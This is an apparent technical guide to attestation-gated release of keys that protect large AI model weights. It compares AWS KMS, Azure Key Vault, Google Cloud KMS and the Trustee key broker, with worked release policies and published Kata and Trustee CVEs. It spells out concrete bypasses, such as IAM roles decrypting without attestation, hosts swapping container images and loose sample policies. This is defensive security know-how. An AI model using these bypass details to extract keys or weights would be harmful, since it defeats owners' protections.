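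Google labels a production version of Confidential Space STABLE while it supports that version, normally for about six months. Requiring the label also excludes debug images, which never have it. The developer chooses D, the digest of the container, but Google decides which operating-system images are STABLE. Google can therefore withdraw an image with a serious flaw without waiting for every customer to edit a policy, but the developer has delegated one of the reference values to the host.

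Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists AMD SEV and Intel TDX among the possible hardware values, but not SEV-SNP. SEV is AMD's earlier design and lacks SEV-SNP's protection against a hypervisor that alters the VM's memory, so TDX looks like the better choice for weights. A TDX token includes the platform's patch status, but only as of when Google began rolling out the firmware. Google doesn't promise that its machines keep up with Intel's later updates.

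Of the three, only Google documents conditions that cover the GPU. A condition can require confidential mode to be on and can check the GPU's model, driver version and firmware version. However, Confidential Space supports only a single H100, whose 80 GB of memory can't hold a 1 TB model. Google also says that the claim about confidential mode attests only the GPU's driver, not the entire device. These conditions are therefore a useful safeguard against an accidentally unprotected GPU, but they provide weaker evidence than a report signed by the GPU and checked by the key service.

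None of the token's documented claims contains a public key for encrypting the reply. The workload can request a token with up to six nonces and could put the hash of a public key in one of them, but the standard exchange doesn't use this option. Protection of the returned data key therefore depends on the TLS connection between the workload and Cloud KMS. Unless the developer has restricted the credential further, anyone who copies it out of the workload can use it elsewhere until it expires, and Cloud KMS has no attested key with which to encrypt the reply so that only the workload can read it.

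### Decrypting a data key or exporting the wrapping key

AWS and Google keep the wrapping key inside the service and unwrap data keys on request. Azure exports the wrapping key to the VM. For a developer with one model and one server, the result is much the same, since either way the server gets the data key and can decrypt the weights. The difference matters when one wrapping key protects several data keys.

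A developer might release 20 versions of a model, each with its own data key under the same wrapping key, and an attacker might break into one server after it has passed attestation. On AWS, the attacker has to send KMS a separate request for each of the other 19 data keys. KMS can refuse if the policy restricts the encryption context, and the developer can cut off the server's access after noticing the first few requests. On Azure, the compromised VM already has the private key that unwraps all 20. It doesn't need to contact Key Vault again, so changing the release policy at that point wouldn't stop the attacker. The obvious precaution is to create a separate exportable key for each version.

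AWS records KMS requests in CloudTrail, its audit logging service. For an attested request from an enclave, AWS's *Logging API calls for the Nitro Enclaves with Amazon CloudTrail* shows log entries with the time, the account, the wrapping key, the enclave's identifier and the hash of its image. A developer can therefore count how often each approved image requested a data key, and from which enclave.

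According to AWS's *Monitoring attested requests*, these fields appear only if the request included an attestation document. If only enclaves should use the wrapping key, a successful Decrypt entry without these fields means someone obtained a data key without attestation. An alarm on such entries would take little to set up and would catch many policy errors within minutes.

Key Vault can record the release of a key but not what the VM does with it afterwards, because the unwrapping happens in the VM's memory. Cloud KMS handles each decryption, but it receives a credential instead of the attestation evidence. An investigator can connect a decryption to a particular container image only if the developer chose to include claims that identify the image in the credential.

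On all three clouds, the log ends once the data key has arrived, so it can't be used to tell whether a server only loaded the weights onto its GPU or also wrote them to disk.

### When one company is host, verifier and key store

A developer who asks for attestation usually wants protection from the host. In cloud key services, the company that runs the host also checks the evidence and keeps the key, which limits what the evidence can prove.

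AWS's design concentrates the most trust in the provider. The Nitro Hypervisor signs NitroTPM's attestation documents, and KMS does not accept documents signed with a customer's certificate. The usual threat model for confidential VMs treats the hypervisor as hostile, but here the customer relies on it to attest to the machine's state. If AWS chose to deceive a customer, or was compelled to, it could sign a document containing any measurement.

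On Azure and on Google's TDX machines, AMD or Intel hardware produces the evidence, so the cloud provider can't simply write its own. But the chip maker's signature constrains the provider only if someone outside the provider checks it before the key is released. Azure's Key Vault checks a token signed by another Microsoft service rather than AMD's signature, and that service could issue a token for a machine that doesn't exist. Google's identity pool likewise relies on Google's verifier.

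Customers must also trust the key store. Trail of Bits thinks that KMS most likely ends its TLS connections outside the HSM, and that it probably also encrypts replies to the attested key there. If so, data keys exist briefly in plaintext on ordinary AWS servers, where an insider could in theory intercept or replace them. This is an outside reviewer's inference, and AWS may have controls that neither Trail of Bits nor customers can see.

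The customer's own administrators can also undo the check, because on each cloud somebody has permission to edit the key's policy. AWS lets a developer block all further changes to a key's policy, including the developer's own. But Trail of Bits points out that AWS Support can restore the default policy at the key owner's request, and the default lets the owner's account decrypt without attestation. Trail of Bits doesn't know how AWS authenticates such requests, and knows of no public, tamper-evident log where outsiders could see that a key policy had changed.

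Azure has a similar lock. *KeyReleasePolicy interface*, a programming reference for Key Vault, describes an "immutable" setting that permanently prevents changes to the release policy. The setting is off in Microsoft's example. Turning it on does not lock the verifier's policy, which Microsoft says determines the contents of the token. A customer who runs a private instance of Azure Attestation therefore has two policies to guard. On Google, whoever administers the identity pool and the permissions on the key has the equivalent power. NCC Group, a security company that reviewed a preview of Confidential Space, urged Google to advise customers on securing these settings.

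Even if the provider controls everything, attestation still protects against a thief with stolen credentials, a customer's employee who starts an unapproved image, and a rogue host administrator who has no power over the verifier or the key service. It doesn't protect against the provider acting as a whole, or an intruder who has taken over its attestation or key service, but for many developers these attackers are less likely.

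Moving only the key to another company adds limited protection. Google's tokens can carry tags readable by AWS's access system, so a developer can run the model on Google's machines and keep the wrapping key in AWS KMS. NCC Group (2025) warned that in this setup, a policy that doesn't check for STABLE could admit a debug image. Even with a correct policy, AWS would be relying on Google's claims about Google's machine. KMS also couldn't encrypt its reply under an attested key, because the Recipient parameter accepts only AWS's own evidence.

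Using a verifier outside the cloud provider would help more. Intel runs one that checks a machine's CPU and up to eight NVIDIA GPUs in one request, with NVIDIA's service verifying the GPUs. That would cover much larger models than Confidential Space can. However, getting a cloud key service to accept the result is difficult. Microsoft's documentation rules it out or at best leaves it uncertain, and AWS KMS conditions test only AWS's own attestation documents. A developer who wants an outside verifier will probably need a different key service too.

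### The three services compared

| | AWS KMS | Azure Key Vault Premium or Managed HSM | Google Cloud KMS with Confidential Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEEs covered | Nitro Enclaves, and whole EC2 servers with NitroTPM | Intel SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP for VMs and containers | AMD SEV and Intel TDX |
| GPU evidence | No documented condition | No claim in the sample token or policies | Mode, model, driver and firmware of one H100 |
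| Verifier | KMS itself | Microsoft Azure Attestation | Google Cloud Attestation |
| Form of reply | Data key, encrypted to the attested public key | Exported wrapping key, encrypted to the attested public key | Data key, protected by TLS only |
| Who could override the check | Anyone who can edit the key policy; AWS Support; AWS | Anyone who can edit the release policy (unless immutable) or the attestation policy; Microsoft | Anyone who can edit the pool's condition or the key's permissions; Google |

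## Key brokers that do not depend on the cloud provider

A developer who doesn't want the company that runs the host to check the evidence and keep the key can run a key broker, a service that checks attestation and then releases a secret held by the broker or another store. Suppose the developer serves the 1 TB model from Azure, Google Cloud and a bank's own data centre. With the cloud key services, the developer would need one release policy in Azure's grammar, another written as a Google attribute condition, and a separate arrangement for the bank. A single broker on a machine the developer controls can release the data key to all three sites.

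Intel's *Enhance Cloud Security Posture Management with Confidential VM*, an older technology guide, proposes a similar split. Its design connects a confidential VM in a public cloud to a trusted private cloud through an attestation service, a broker and HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secret store. Arm notes that several open-source brokers now exist. One is Trustee, the attestation and key-release part of Confidential Containers, which NVIDIA's reference architecture builds on.

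### What the cloud provider still controls

Running a broker takes the release decision away from the cloud provider, but the evidence still comes from the provider's machines. According to *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025), customers can fetch raw evidence directly on AWS and Google Cloud but not on Azure. *KRAB*, a framework for grading confidential-computing systems, explains that Microsoft's software sits between an Azure VM and the processor and handles the requests for evidence. A broker outside Azure therefore still has to trust that software.

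Sardar also points out that in every public cloud, the customer depends on the provider to identify the machine and its location. A developer therefore can't use a broker to prove that the weights stay in one country.

*KRAB* considers relying on a large cloud provider a legitimate engineering choice, partly because such companies usually protect their buildings better than smaller hosts do. Physical security matters for model weights because some physical attacks let an attacker forge evidence that a broker would accept. A strict broker that releases the key to a poorly guarded site may protect the weights less well than AWS KMS does in Amazon's own data centres.

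### The parts of Trustee

Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee* splits the work between three services on the trusted side and two components inside the confidential VM, which the project calls the guest.

| Component | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Key Broker Service (KBS) | Trusted side | Receives all requests from guests and releases secrets |
| Attestation Service | Trusted side | Checks the hardware evidence and issues a token |
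| Reference Value Provider Service | Trusted side | Extracts reference values from software manifests and supplies them to the Attestation Service |
| Attestation Agent | Guest | Collects evidence from the hardware |
| Confidential Data Hub | Guest | Requests secrets and hands them to the workload |

In RFC 9334's terms, the Attestation Service is the verifier and the Key Broker Service is the relying party. Each applies its own policy. NVIDIA's *Attestation* explains that Trustee by default denies requests from clients that haven't presented valid evidence.

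The Attestation Service has a verifier module for each kind of hardware, which translates the chip maker's binary format into claims. The service condenses these claims into a token with the same structure for every platform, so the developer can write one release rule for the AMD server in Azure and the Intel server at the bank. The reference values still differ by platform, and somebody has to keep them current.

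### The messages and their fields

The protocol uses HTTPS and JSON Web Encryption, a standard format for encrypted messages, according to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Attestation and Verification* (2022). The field names below come from *kbs_types/lib.rs*, the source file on Docs.rs that defines the messages.

| Message | Sender | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | Guest | version; tee; extra-params |
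| 2. Challenge | Broker | nonce; extra-params |
| 3. Attestation | Guest | runtime-data (nonce, tee-pubkey); tee-evidence (primary_evidence, additional_evidence); optionally init-data (format, body) |
| 4. Token | Broker | The signed result from the Attestation Service |
| 5. Resource request | Guest | The token and the path of the secret |
| 6. Response | Broker | protected (alg, enc); encrypted_key; iv; ciphertext; tag; optionally aad |

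The tee field in the first message identifies the guest's hardware. Its values include "snp", "tdx" and "cca" (Arm's design). Azure's VMs have their own values because their evidence arrives through a virtual security chip. There is no value for AWS Nitro Enclaves, so a developer who uses them would need AWS KMS or another broker.

After the challenge, the guest generates a temporary key pair, whose public half is tee-pubkey. It can be an RSA or an elliptic-curve key. The guest then hashes the values that it wants to tie to the evidence and asks the processor to sign a report containing the hash. In outline:

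report data = H(nonce, tee-pubkey, evidence from other devices)

The guest also sends the values themselves, so Trustee can recompute the hash and compare it with the signed one. A substituted key or an old nonce makes the two hashes differ.

If the evidence passes, the guest receives a token. The source file includes code that converts tee-pubkey into the token's format, so the token can carry the key to whichever broker later encrypts the reply.

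The guest then requests a particular secret, called a resource in Trustee. Each resource has a three-part path, such as "llm/data-key/v2" for the data key of the model's second version. The full address can also include a host and port, but in practice Trustee ignores them, so the developer can move the broker without renaming every secret.

### How the broker encrypts the reply

The broker doesn't encrypt the data key directly to the guest's public key. It uses another layer of envelope encryption:

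1. The broker encrypts the data key with a fresh symmetric key. The result is ciphertext, with iv as the nonce and tag as the authentication tag.
2. It protects the symmetric key with tee-pubkey and puts the result in encrypted_key.
3. It names both algorithms in the protected header: alg for the symmetric key and enc for the secret itself.

The authentication tag also covers the header, so decryption fails if the host changes the named algorithms. The guest uses its private key to recover the symmetric key, then the 32-byte data key, and finally the weights.

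If the broker refuses a request, it returns an error with the fields `type` and `detail`. In NVIDIA's test, a client without a TEE asks for a secret and gets the type "PolicyDeny" and the detail "Access denied by policy".

### A host that supplies its own broker

This encryption keeps the data key secret from the host, but it doesn't prove who sent the reply. Anyone who has seen tee-pubkey can encrypt a different data key to it. A malicious host could run a fake broker, accept the guest's evidence without checking it, and send a data key that decrypts a model the host has tampered with. The real weights would stay secret, but users would be talking to the tampered model.

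The guest needs a trustworthy way to recognise the real broker. The basic example in the Trustee documentation gives the guest an unencrypted HTTP address, which doesn't let it verify the broker's identity. *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), by kvant, a company that runs AI products on a Kubernetes cluster, describes a stronger arrangement. kvant puts the broker's address and TLS certificate in init-data, configuration that the host passes to the guest at startup. The hardware evidence includes a hash of init-data, so the evidence changes if the host alters the address.

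A fake broker would ignore that change, but the real broker would refuse to release the data key to the altered guest. Users could detect the substitution only if they checked the guest's evidence before sending it any data, and would otherwise have no protection from it.

### Evidence from the GPU

When a guest has a GPU, the Attestation Agent collects the GPU's evidence first and includes its hash in the report data of the CPU's evidence, so the CPU's signature covers both. Confidential Containers says this prevents anyone from removing, replacing or recombining the GPU evidence in transit. The token contains a separate result for each device, so a release rule can require both to pass.

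Before the key leaves the trusted side, a broker gives the developer a verdict on evidence that the GPU itself signed. None of the three cloud key services documents this check. The measured software must still ensure that the same GPU receives the weights.

### One broker or two

Confidential Containers' *Key Broker Service* describes two deployments, named after the two message routes in RFC 9334. In background-check mode, a single broker with its own Attestation Service handles both attestation and key release, which suits a developer who runs the whole deployment.

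In passport mode, one broker verifies the evidence and issues a token, and a second broker accepts the token and releases the secret. The developer could put the verifying broker near the inference servers and keep the broker with the data keys at headquarters. The key-holding broker never handles evidence, but it has to trust every token the verifying broker signs. An intruder who takes over the verifying broker can issue a token for a machine that doesn't exist, as the cloud provider could with its own verifier.

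The developer can also keep the keys and have Intel check the evidence. According to Confidential Containers' *Key Broker Service (KBS)*, the broker can use Intel Trust Authority instead of Trustee's Attestation Service. The cloud key services make this arrangement difficult.

### Where the broker gets the key

Trustee can store secrets itself or fetch them from another system. The choice affects who can get the data key without attestation.

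| Storage | Where the data key is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Local files, the default | A directory on the broker's machine | Anyone who can read the directory has the key |
| Hardware security module | In the module, as a plain secret | The broker still receives the key in plaintext |
| HashiCorp Vault or OpenBao | At a path in the secret store | The broker logs in with a token that an intruder could steal |
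| Azure Key Vault | In the vault, with a copy mounted into the broker | Microsoft again holds the key |
| Alibaba Cloud KMS | In the cloud service, as a named secret | The broker ignores most of the secret's path |

Trustee's broker needs its secrets in plaintext, so the hardware security module (HSM) stores the data key as a generic secret, which the broker reads back when a guest requests it. This protects the data key less than keeping a wrapping key inside the HSM would. A thief who copies the broker's disk doesn't get the data key directly, but could get the HSM's password from the configuration. An intruder who can read the broker's memory can get the data key the next time a guest requests it.

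The Alibaba connection could defeat a release policy. Trustee translates a path into a secret name by taking only the last part, so "production/data-key/v2" and "test/data-key/v2" both lead to a secret called "v2". If the developer's policy lets test machines read everything under "test", they can request "test/data-key/v2" and receive the production key. To avoid this, the developer has to give every secret's path a unique last part.

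Confidential Containers' instructions for Azure give the broker's account the "Key Vault Administrator" role. The broker only needs to read secrets, so a read-only role would be safer. With the documented role, an intruder who takes over the broker could also alter or delete the keys in the vault.

Vault seems the most practical option for a developer who already uses it. NVIDIA FLARE's *HashiCorp Vault and Trustee KBS Joint Deployment Guide*, written for a system that trains models across several organisations, uses Vault to store the secrets and Trustee to check who may have them. Trustee supports only version 1 of Vault's key-value store, where overwriting a data key erases the old one, so each model version should have its own path.

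### Who checks the broker

The broker decides which machines to trust, but the protocol provides no evidence about the broker itself. The Confidential Containers project says to run Trustee in a trusted environment, such as a local server, a trusted third party or another TEE. If the developer installs Trustee on a Kubernetes cluster with the project's installer, the whole cluster must be trustworthy.

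Running the broker on an ordinary VM rented from the company that hosts the inference servers would undo much of the benefit. That company's administrators could read the data key from the VM's memory without attacking a confidential VM or forging attestation evidence.

The broker's administrator has even more power. Trustee protects its administrative functions with a key pair. The standard Docker installation generates this pair automatically and leaves the private key in a file on the broker's machine. Anyone with the private key can reconfigure the broker, for example by replacing a release policy with one that accepts every machine. With the default storage, someone who can log in to the broker's machine as an administrator can read the 32-byte data key from a file without changing any policy.

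The developer also has to know which software the broker runs. NVIDIA warns that the Docker configuration in Trustee 0.21.0 downloads the images labeled "latest", which are not the 0.21.0 images. A developer could therefore check the source code of one version but run another. NVIDIA lists exact image identifiers to use instead.

### Running the broker inside a TEE

kvant runs Trustee inside IBM Secure Execution, a TEE on IBM's mainframe-class servers, and says that even the operator can't reach inside. Putting the broker in a TEE stops the host's administrators from reading its memory. It also allows the broker to produce evidence, so the developer can check its measurement before uploading a data key.

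Somebody still has to check that evidence, but this is a much smaller task. If one broker serves 200 inference servers, the developer has to approve only one measurement by hand, and the broker checks the 200 servers. The developer can check the broker from an office computer with a copy of the reference value, without another broker. Using IBM hardware for the broker and AMD or Intel hardware for inference also keeps a flaw in one company's TEE from exposing both.

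A TEE doesn't restrict someone who has the administrator's private key, because the administrative functions are part of the approved software. The developer could fix this by building the policies into the broker image with no way to change them, so that any new policy produces a new measurement. This would make routine updates slower. After a restart, the broker would also have to recover its stored secrets without exposing them to the host.

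kvant calls the result "something close to unbreakable", which seems too strong. Its post doesn't explain who holds the broker's administrator key or how customers can check the broker's evidence. A customer who can't check it has to take kvant's word for what runs there, and kvant also operates the cluster that the broker is supposed to judge.

### Designs that split the broker from the key

*C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, avoids giving the plaintext key to the central broker. The customer, here the model's developer, runs a small deposit service that holds the data key. A release works as follows:

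1. The confidential workload asks the cluster's broker for the data key.
2. The broker checks its release conditions, including whether the policy for this key permits this combination of launch measurement and container digest.
3. It forwards the request to the deposit service, together with the workload's attestation report and the public key that the report covers.
4. The deposit service checks the report again, using the hardware vendor's root of trust.
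5. It encrypts the data key to the workload's public key and returns only the ciphertext.

An intruder who takes over the broker can send false requests but can't get the key from the broker alone, because the deposit service rejects any request without valid evidence. The customer also takes part in every release and can refuse it. The release policies specify software measurements, not machines, so the deposit service would be a sensible place to add a list of approved chips.

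This seems to divide trust better than a standard Trustee installation when the host wants to run the broker. It is somewhat less convenient for the developer, because the deposit service has to be online whenever a server starts. *C8s* keeps direct release by the broker as a fallback for customers who can't run a deposit service.

Intel's *Key Broker Service* (2024) describes a broker that connects Intel Trust Authority, which verifies the evidence, to existing key managers that use KMIP, a standard key-management protocol. The broker checks the verifier's token against a "key transfer policy" before it releases a key. Intel's *Key Broker Service installation and configuration* (2025) lists the requirements as an Intel Trust Authority account and either HashiCorp Vault or PyKMIP, an open-source key manager. A company that already uses such a key manager can add attestation without moving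 its keys, but it then depends on Intel instead of the cloud provider.

### Formal verification of the protocol

A formal proof could show whether Trustee's messages achieve their purpose against an attacker who controls the network. For key release, it would have to establish two properties:

- The attacker never learns a secret that the broker has released to an approved guest.
- Whenever the broker encrypts a secret to a public key, an approved guest generated that key and tied it to the broker's current nonce.

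The Confidential Computing Consortium has a project to verify the Key Broker Service in this way. Sardar leads the project, according to the biography published with Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*. The 2025 slides link to a repository for the work. No result appears to be public yet, so developers should treat the protocol's security as plausible but unproven.

Similar protocols have failed this kind of analysis. One is attested TLS, which combines attestation with a TLS connection. Sardar (2026) describes modelling it in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. This revealed attacks on Intel's version and on a draft internet standard. Follow-up work revealed others in production systems, including a Meta system that Trail of Bits had reviewed extensively without finding them.

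These attacks don't automatically apply to Trustee, because its broker encrypts each secret to the attested key rather than relying on the TLS connection to hide it from the host. Still, they show that experienced reviewers can miss flaws in how a protocol ties evidence to a recipient. Even a proof of the protocol's security would cover only its messages, so it wouldn't rule out a stolen administrator key, a programming error in the broker or a release policy that accepts the wrong machine.

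## Release policies and the errors that defeat them

A key broker can verify every signature correctly and still send the data key to an attacker if its release policy checks too little. According to the Confidential Containers guide *Policies*, Trustee's default resource policy accepts any request whose evidence comes from a real TEE and guarantees nothing about the TCB. Someone who rents a confidential VM and runs their own software on it could therefore qualify for the key.

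### What a sound policy tests

Suppose the developer wants the broker to release "llm/data-key/v2", the data key for version 2 of the 1 TB model, only to approved AMD servers with eight B200 GPUs each. The policy should include ten tests.

| Test | What an attacker can do without it |
|---|---|
| The hardware type is AMD SEV-SNP | Run the image in a weaker TEE, or send test evidence from a machine with no TEE, and read the weights from memory |
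| The TCB version is recent enough | Use a genuine machine with old firmware and exploit a known flaw |
| The guest firmware is approved | Start the VM with firmware that loads a tampered kernel |
| The kernel and boot configuration are approved | Add a boot option that turns off disk checks or opens a root shell |
| The workload image is approved | Run a serving program that also copies the weights to disk |
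| The GPUs are in confidential mode with approved firmware | Attach an unprotected GPU and read the weights from its memory |
| Debug mode is off | Read the VM's memory through the hardware's debug functions |
| The evidence is fresh | Break into a VM and keep using the token it obtained earlier |
| The machine may have this particular key | Use a machine approved for a small test model to get this model's key |
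| The machine belongs to an approved deployment | Run the approved image on their own server and attack the hardware in private |

These tests assume genuine evidence. A forged report signed with a stolen hardware key can contain whatever values the policy requires.

Prowler, a tool that scans cloud accounts for insecure settings, recommends pairing an image hash with something that identifies the deployment, so that a leaked image can't use the key elsewhere. But the identifier can be too specific. A sample key policy from AWS tests seven values from a Nitro Enclave, including PCR4. *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a guide from the confidential-computing vendor Anjuna, identifies PCR4 as the ID of the server instance, so the sample policy would deny the key to a replacement server. For a group of servers, it is more practical to test PCR3, which identifies the parent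 instance's role.

Developers should also be careful about copying Trustee's sample policies. In the Confidential Containers guide, the sample policies that check attestation results check only the first CPU's result. Trustee's token has a separate result for each GPU, so if a developer used one of these policies unchanged, the broker would release the key whatever state the GPUs were in.

Another sample tests only the path of the requested secret. The guide describes it as restricting requests to certain repositories, which are the first part of the path. But the rule checks item 1, and the policy language, Rego, counts from 0, so the rule seems to check the second part, which is "data-key" in "llm/data-key/v2". Test and production models may well share that part.

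### A worked policy

The policy below expresses the ten tests in nine lines, because one SEV-SNP launch measurement covers the guest firmware, the kernel and the boot configuration. The version numbers and hashes are invented. The init-data, which the host passes to the guest at startup, includes the list of container images the guest may run.

```
Refuse unless every line is true.
A line is false if its claim is missing.

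1  requested key = "llm/data-key/v2"
2  nonce = the broker's nonce for this session, and token age ≤ 5 minutes
3  CPU type = AMD SEV-SNP
4  CPU firmware version ≥ 24, and microcode version ≥ 219
5  CPU debug mode = off
6  launch measurement = a41c...
7  init-data hash = 77e0...
8  number of GPUs = 8, and each is a B200 with approved firmware
   and confidential mode on
9  chip identifier is on the list of approved servers
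```

Line 8 counts the GPUs because a rule requiring every GPU in the token to pass would also be satisfied if the token listed no GPUs.

The first set of evidence comes from an approved server. The second comes from the same server after a host administrator has replaced the serving image with one that works normally but also writes the weights to disk.

| Line | Approved image | Altered image |
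|---|---|---|
| 1. Requested key | llm/data-key/v2: true | llm/data-key/v2: true |
| 2. Freshness | Correct nonce, 4 seconds old: true | Correct nonce, 6 seconds old: true |
| 3. CPU type | SEV-SNP: true | SEV-SNP: true |
| 4. CPU versions | 24 and 219: true | 24 and 219: true |
| 5. Debug mode | Off: true | Off: true |
| 6. Launch measurement | a41c...: true | a41c...: true |
| 7. Init-data hash | 77e0...: true | **c93b...: false** |
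| 8. GPUs | Eight approved B200s: true | Eight approved B200s: true |
| 9. Chip identifier | On the list: true | On the list: true |
| Result | Release | Refuse |

The launch measurement is the same in both cases because the hardware does not measure the container image at launch. The guest would normally refuse to run the altered image because it isn't on the guest's list, so the administrator has to edit the list, which changes the init-data hash.

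The administrator could instead keep the approved hash in the evidence and give the guest the edited list. An approved guest would detect the mismatch and stop. The administrator would have to alter the guest to remove that check, which would change the launch measurement and make line 6 false. But if the developer had left out line 7, the altered image would pass the other eight lines and receive the key.

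### The three policies in Confidential Containers

In Confidential Containers, the developer has to spread these tests over three policies, which different programs enforce.

| Policy | Enforced by | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Agent policy | The Kata Agent, inside the confidential VM | Which of the host's instructions the guest carries out |
| Attestation policy | Trustee's Attestation Service | How the evidence is compared with the reference values |
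| Resource policy | Trustee's Key Broker Service | Which guests receive which secrets |

The host has to give the guest some instructions, for example to start a container or copy in a file. The Kata Agent receives each instruction and is supposed to check it against the agent policy. The developer writes this policy, but the host delivers it in the init-data, whose hash appears in the evidence.

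The Attestation Service then evaluates the evidence and gives each device a status. The best status, "affirming", means the evidence met the attestation policy's requirements. Finally, the resource policy can require that status, the right init-data hash and a particular secret path. In the worked example, the attestation policy would handle most of lines 3 to 6 and 8, and the resource policy would handle lines 1, 7 and 9.

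Each policy relies on the other two:

- If the resource policy doesn't check the init-data, the host can supply an agent policy that permits everything. The guest is genuine and its status is "affirming", so the broker releases the key. The host then tells the agent to run a container that copies the weights.
- If the attestation policy accepts any launch measurement, the host can start a modified guest that ignores the agent policy. The host also sets the init-data field at startup, so it can put the approved hash there. The resource policy then finds both the status and the hash it requires.
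- If the agent policy is too loose, its hash is still the one that the developer approved. Both of Trustee's policies pass, and the host can use a permitted instruction to reach the weights after the key has arrived.

### Published flaws in the three policies

Researchers and maintainers have disclosed several flaws in these components since October 2025. The table draws on entries in two vulnerability databases, OSV (*CVE-2025-61779*, 2025; *CVE-2026-64676*, 2026) and NVD (2026), and on *CVE-2026-77176*, an announcement by Huber (2026), a member of Kata's vulnerability team.

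| Flaw | Affected versions | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-61779 | Trustee before 0.15.0 | Any client could change the attestation policy | Trustee 0.15.0 |
| CVE-2026-41326 | Kata Containers 3.4.0 to 3.28.0; Confidential Containers from 0.9.0 until 0.20.0 | The host could overwrite programs in the guest and extract data | Kata 3.29.0 |
| CVE-2026-64676 | Kata before 4.0.0, if an optional memory feature is on | The host could slow down or disrupt the workload | Kata 4.0.0 |
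| CVE-2026-77176 | Kata with automatically generated agent policies | The host could mount files over sensitive locations or supply its own content | Announced for Kata 4.1.0 |

In the Trustee flaw, the part of the service that accepts new attestation policies did not verify that the sender had the administrator's key. OSV rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10, with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. The confidentiality rating looks too low for a service that guards model weights, because an attacker who can rewrite the attestation policy can give a modified guest an "affirming" status, and many resource policies check little else. A resource policy that also compared the launch measurement with an exact value would have offered some protection.

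The file-copy flaw, CVE-2026-41326, is more troubling because correct Trustee policies would not have stopped it. The agent policy's rule for copying files let the host write anywhere in the workload's image. A host could wait until an approved guest had received the data key and then replace one of the guest's programs. All nine lines of the worked policy would have been true when the broker released the key.

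Red Hat's *CVE-2026-41326* lists no workaround that meets the company's standards, so affected users had to update. Red Hat scores the flaw at 8.8 and NVD scores it at 8.2, partly because NVD rates the impact on integrity as low. That rating is hard to reconcile with an attacker's ability to overwrite programs.

The third flaw shows that a strict agent policy helps only if the agent checks it. NVD's *CVE-2026-64676 Detail* explains that the policy must authorise every call from the host, but the agent skipped this check for two memory-management calls. The host could therefore force the guest to swap or evict memory regardless of the policy. The impact was limited because the flaw did not let the host read memory or run code, and the affected feature is off by default.

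Most developers don't write agent policies by hand. Kata's genpolicy tool generates them, and its rules for mounts and storage were too permissive. MITRE's *CVE-2026-77176* (2026) gives this flaw a score of 8.1. The fix changes the tool but not the policies it has already generated, so a developer presumably also has to generate new agent policies and approve their hashes.

Fixing the file-copy flaw also takes more than installing the new version, because the host chooses which guest to start and can start the vulnerable one again. The developer is protected only once the release policy rejects the old launch measurement or the old init-data hash, depending on where the flaw was.

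### Exact hashes or a trusted signer

A release policy can identify approved software either by listing the exact hash of each image or by accepting every image signed with a certain key. On AWS, a developer would test PCR0 for an enclave's hash or PCR8 for its signing certificate.

Suppose the developer publishes a new serving image every week. With exact hashes, someone has to add the new hash before each rollout and remove the old one afterwards, which means 104 policy changes a year. Containment Chamber's *AWS KMS Policy for TEE Auto-Unseal*, the documentation of a project that unlocks a master key inside Nitro Enclaves, describes the procedure:

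1. Build the new image and record its hash.
2. Change the policy to accept both the old hash and the new one.
3. Move the servers to the new image.
4. Check that they can get the key and that the count of rejected requests is not rising.
5. Remove the old hash.

Step 5 is easy to forget because everything works without it.

With a signer-based rule, the developer makes no policy changes, but after a year the policy accepts all 52 weekly images. If the week 10 image had a flaw that the developer fixed in week 11, a malicious host can still start that image in week 52 and get the key, because the signature proves who approved the image at the time, not whether they would still approve it.

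Trail of Bits prefers PCR0 but accepts PCR8 as an alternative. With PCR8, updates don't require a policy change, so the developer can remove almost everyone's permission to edit the policy. The signing key then needs the same protection that the policy did, because anyone who steals it can sign an image that copies the weights and still satisfies the policy.

A signer-based rule can reject old images by requiring a minimum security version number, if the signed image includes one and it appears in the evidence. Nitro's registers contain hashes, which don't show which image is newer, so on AWS the developer would need a new signing certificate after each serious security fix. The developer would sign the current image with the new certificate and put that certificate's value in the policy in place of the old one, so that the policy rejects every earlier image.

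Sometimes the developer cannot choose the signer. On Azure, Microsoft uses its own key to sign an identity block for each SEV-SNP VM. Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration* describes a verifier that keeps a list of Microsoft's signing keys, identified by their hashes, and lets customers add new ones between software releases. Added keys only supplement the built-in list, so a customer who no longer trusted a built-in key could not remove it with this setting.

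Exact hashes seem worth the extra work for any software that handles the data key or the decrypted model weights. A signer-based rule with a minimum version makes more sense for firmware that the cloud provider updates on its own schedule. If the policy required exact hashes for that firmware, an unannounced update could leave every restarted server unable to load the model.

### How AWS administrators can bypass the attestation condition

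On AWS, a policy can check the right hash and still let people in the developer's account decrypt the data key without an enclave. In an example from Trail of Bits, a key policy has one statement that lets the account's "root" perform every operation on the wrapping key and another that lets the enclave's role decrypt if PCR0 matches. A reader could wrongly conclude that only the root user and the approved enclave can use the key.

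Here, however, "root" means the whole account. AWS's *Default key policy* explains that the first statement lets the account grant permissions on the key through IAM. If an IAM administrator gives an ordinary role permission to decrypt, that role can call KMS without an attestation document. The second statement does not apply to the request, but the first permits it, so KMS returns the data key in plaintext. Anjuna warns that any IAM administrator in the account can bypass the attestation condition this way.

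This is probably a common mistake, because the first statement is AWS's default. KMS adds it whenever a developer creates a key through the programming interface without specifying a policy, and the web console also starts with it. AWS includes it because otherwise deleting a key's only authorised user would make the key unmanageable until AWS Support stepped in.

Key administrators can't use the key for decryption at first, but AWS warns that they can give themselves that permission by editing the key policy or creating a grant. A grant is a permission attached to the key separately from the key policy and any IAM policy, so a reviewer who reads only the policies will miss it.

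As a remedy, AWS suggests excluding the Decrypt operation from the broad statement. An AWS support article instead adds a condition that limits the statement to the actual root user. Prowler's *KMS enclave key has no authorization path that bypasses attestation* recommends an explicit Deny for sensitive operations whenever a request has no attestation document, and Containment Chamber does the same.

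| Remedy | What it stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude Decrypt from the broad statement | Decryption through IAM permissions alone | Other operations, including ReEncrypt, and changes to the key policy |
| Limit the broad statement to the root user | All access through IAM permissions alone | Decryption by the root user, and grants by key administrators |
| Deny sensitive operations without attestation | Unattested use of the listed operations by anyone | Removal of the Deny by someone who can edit the key policy |

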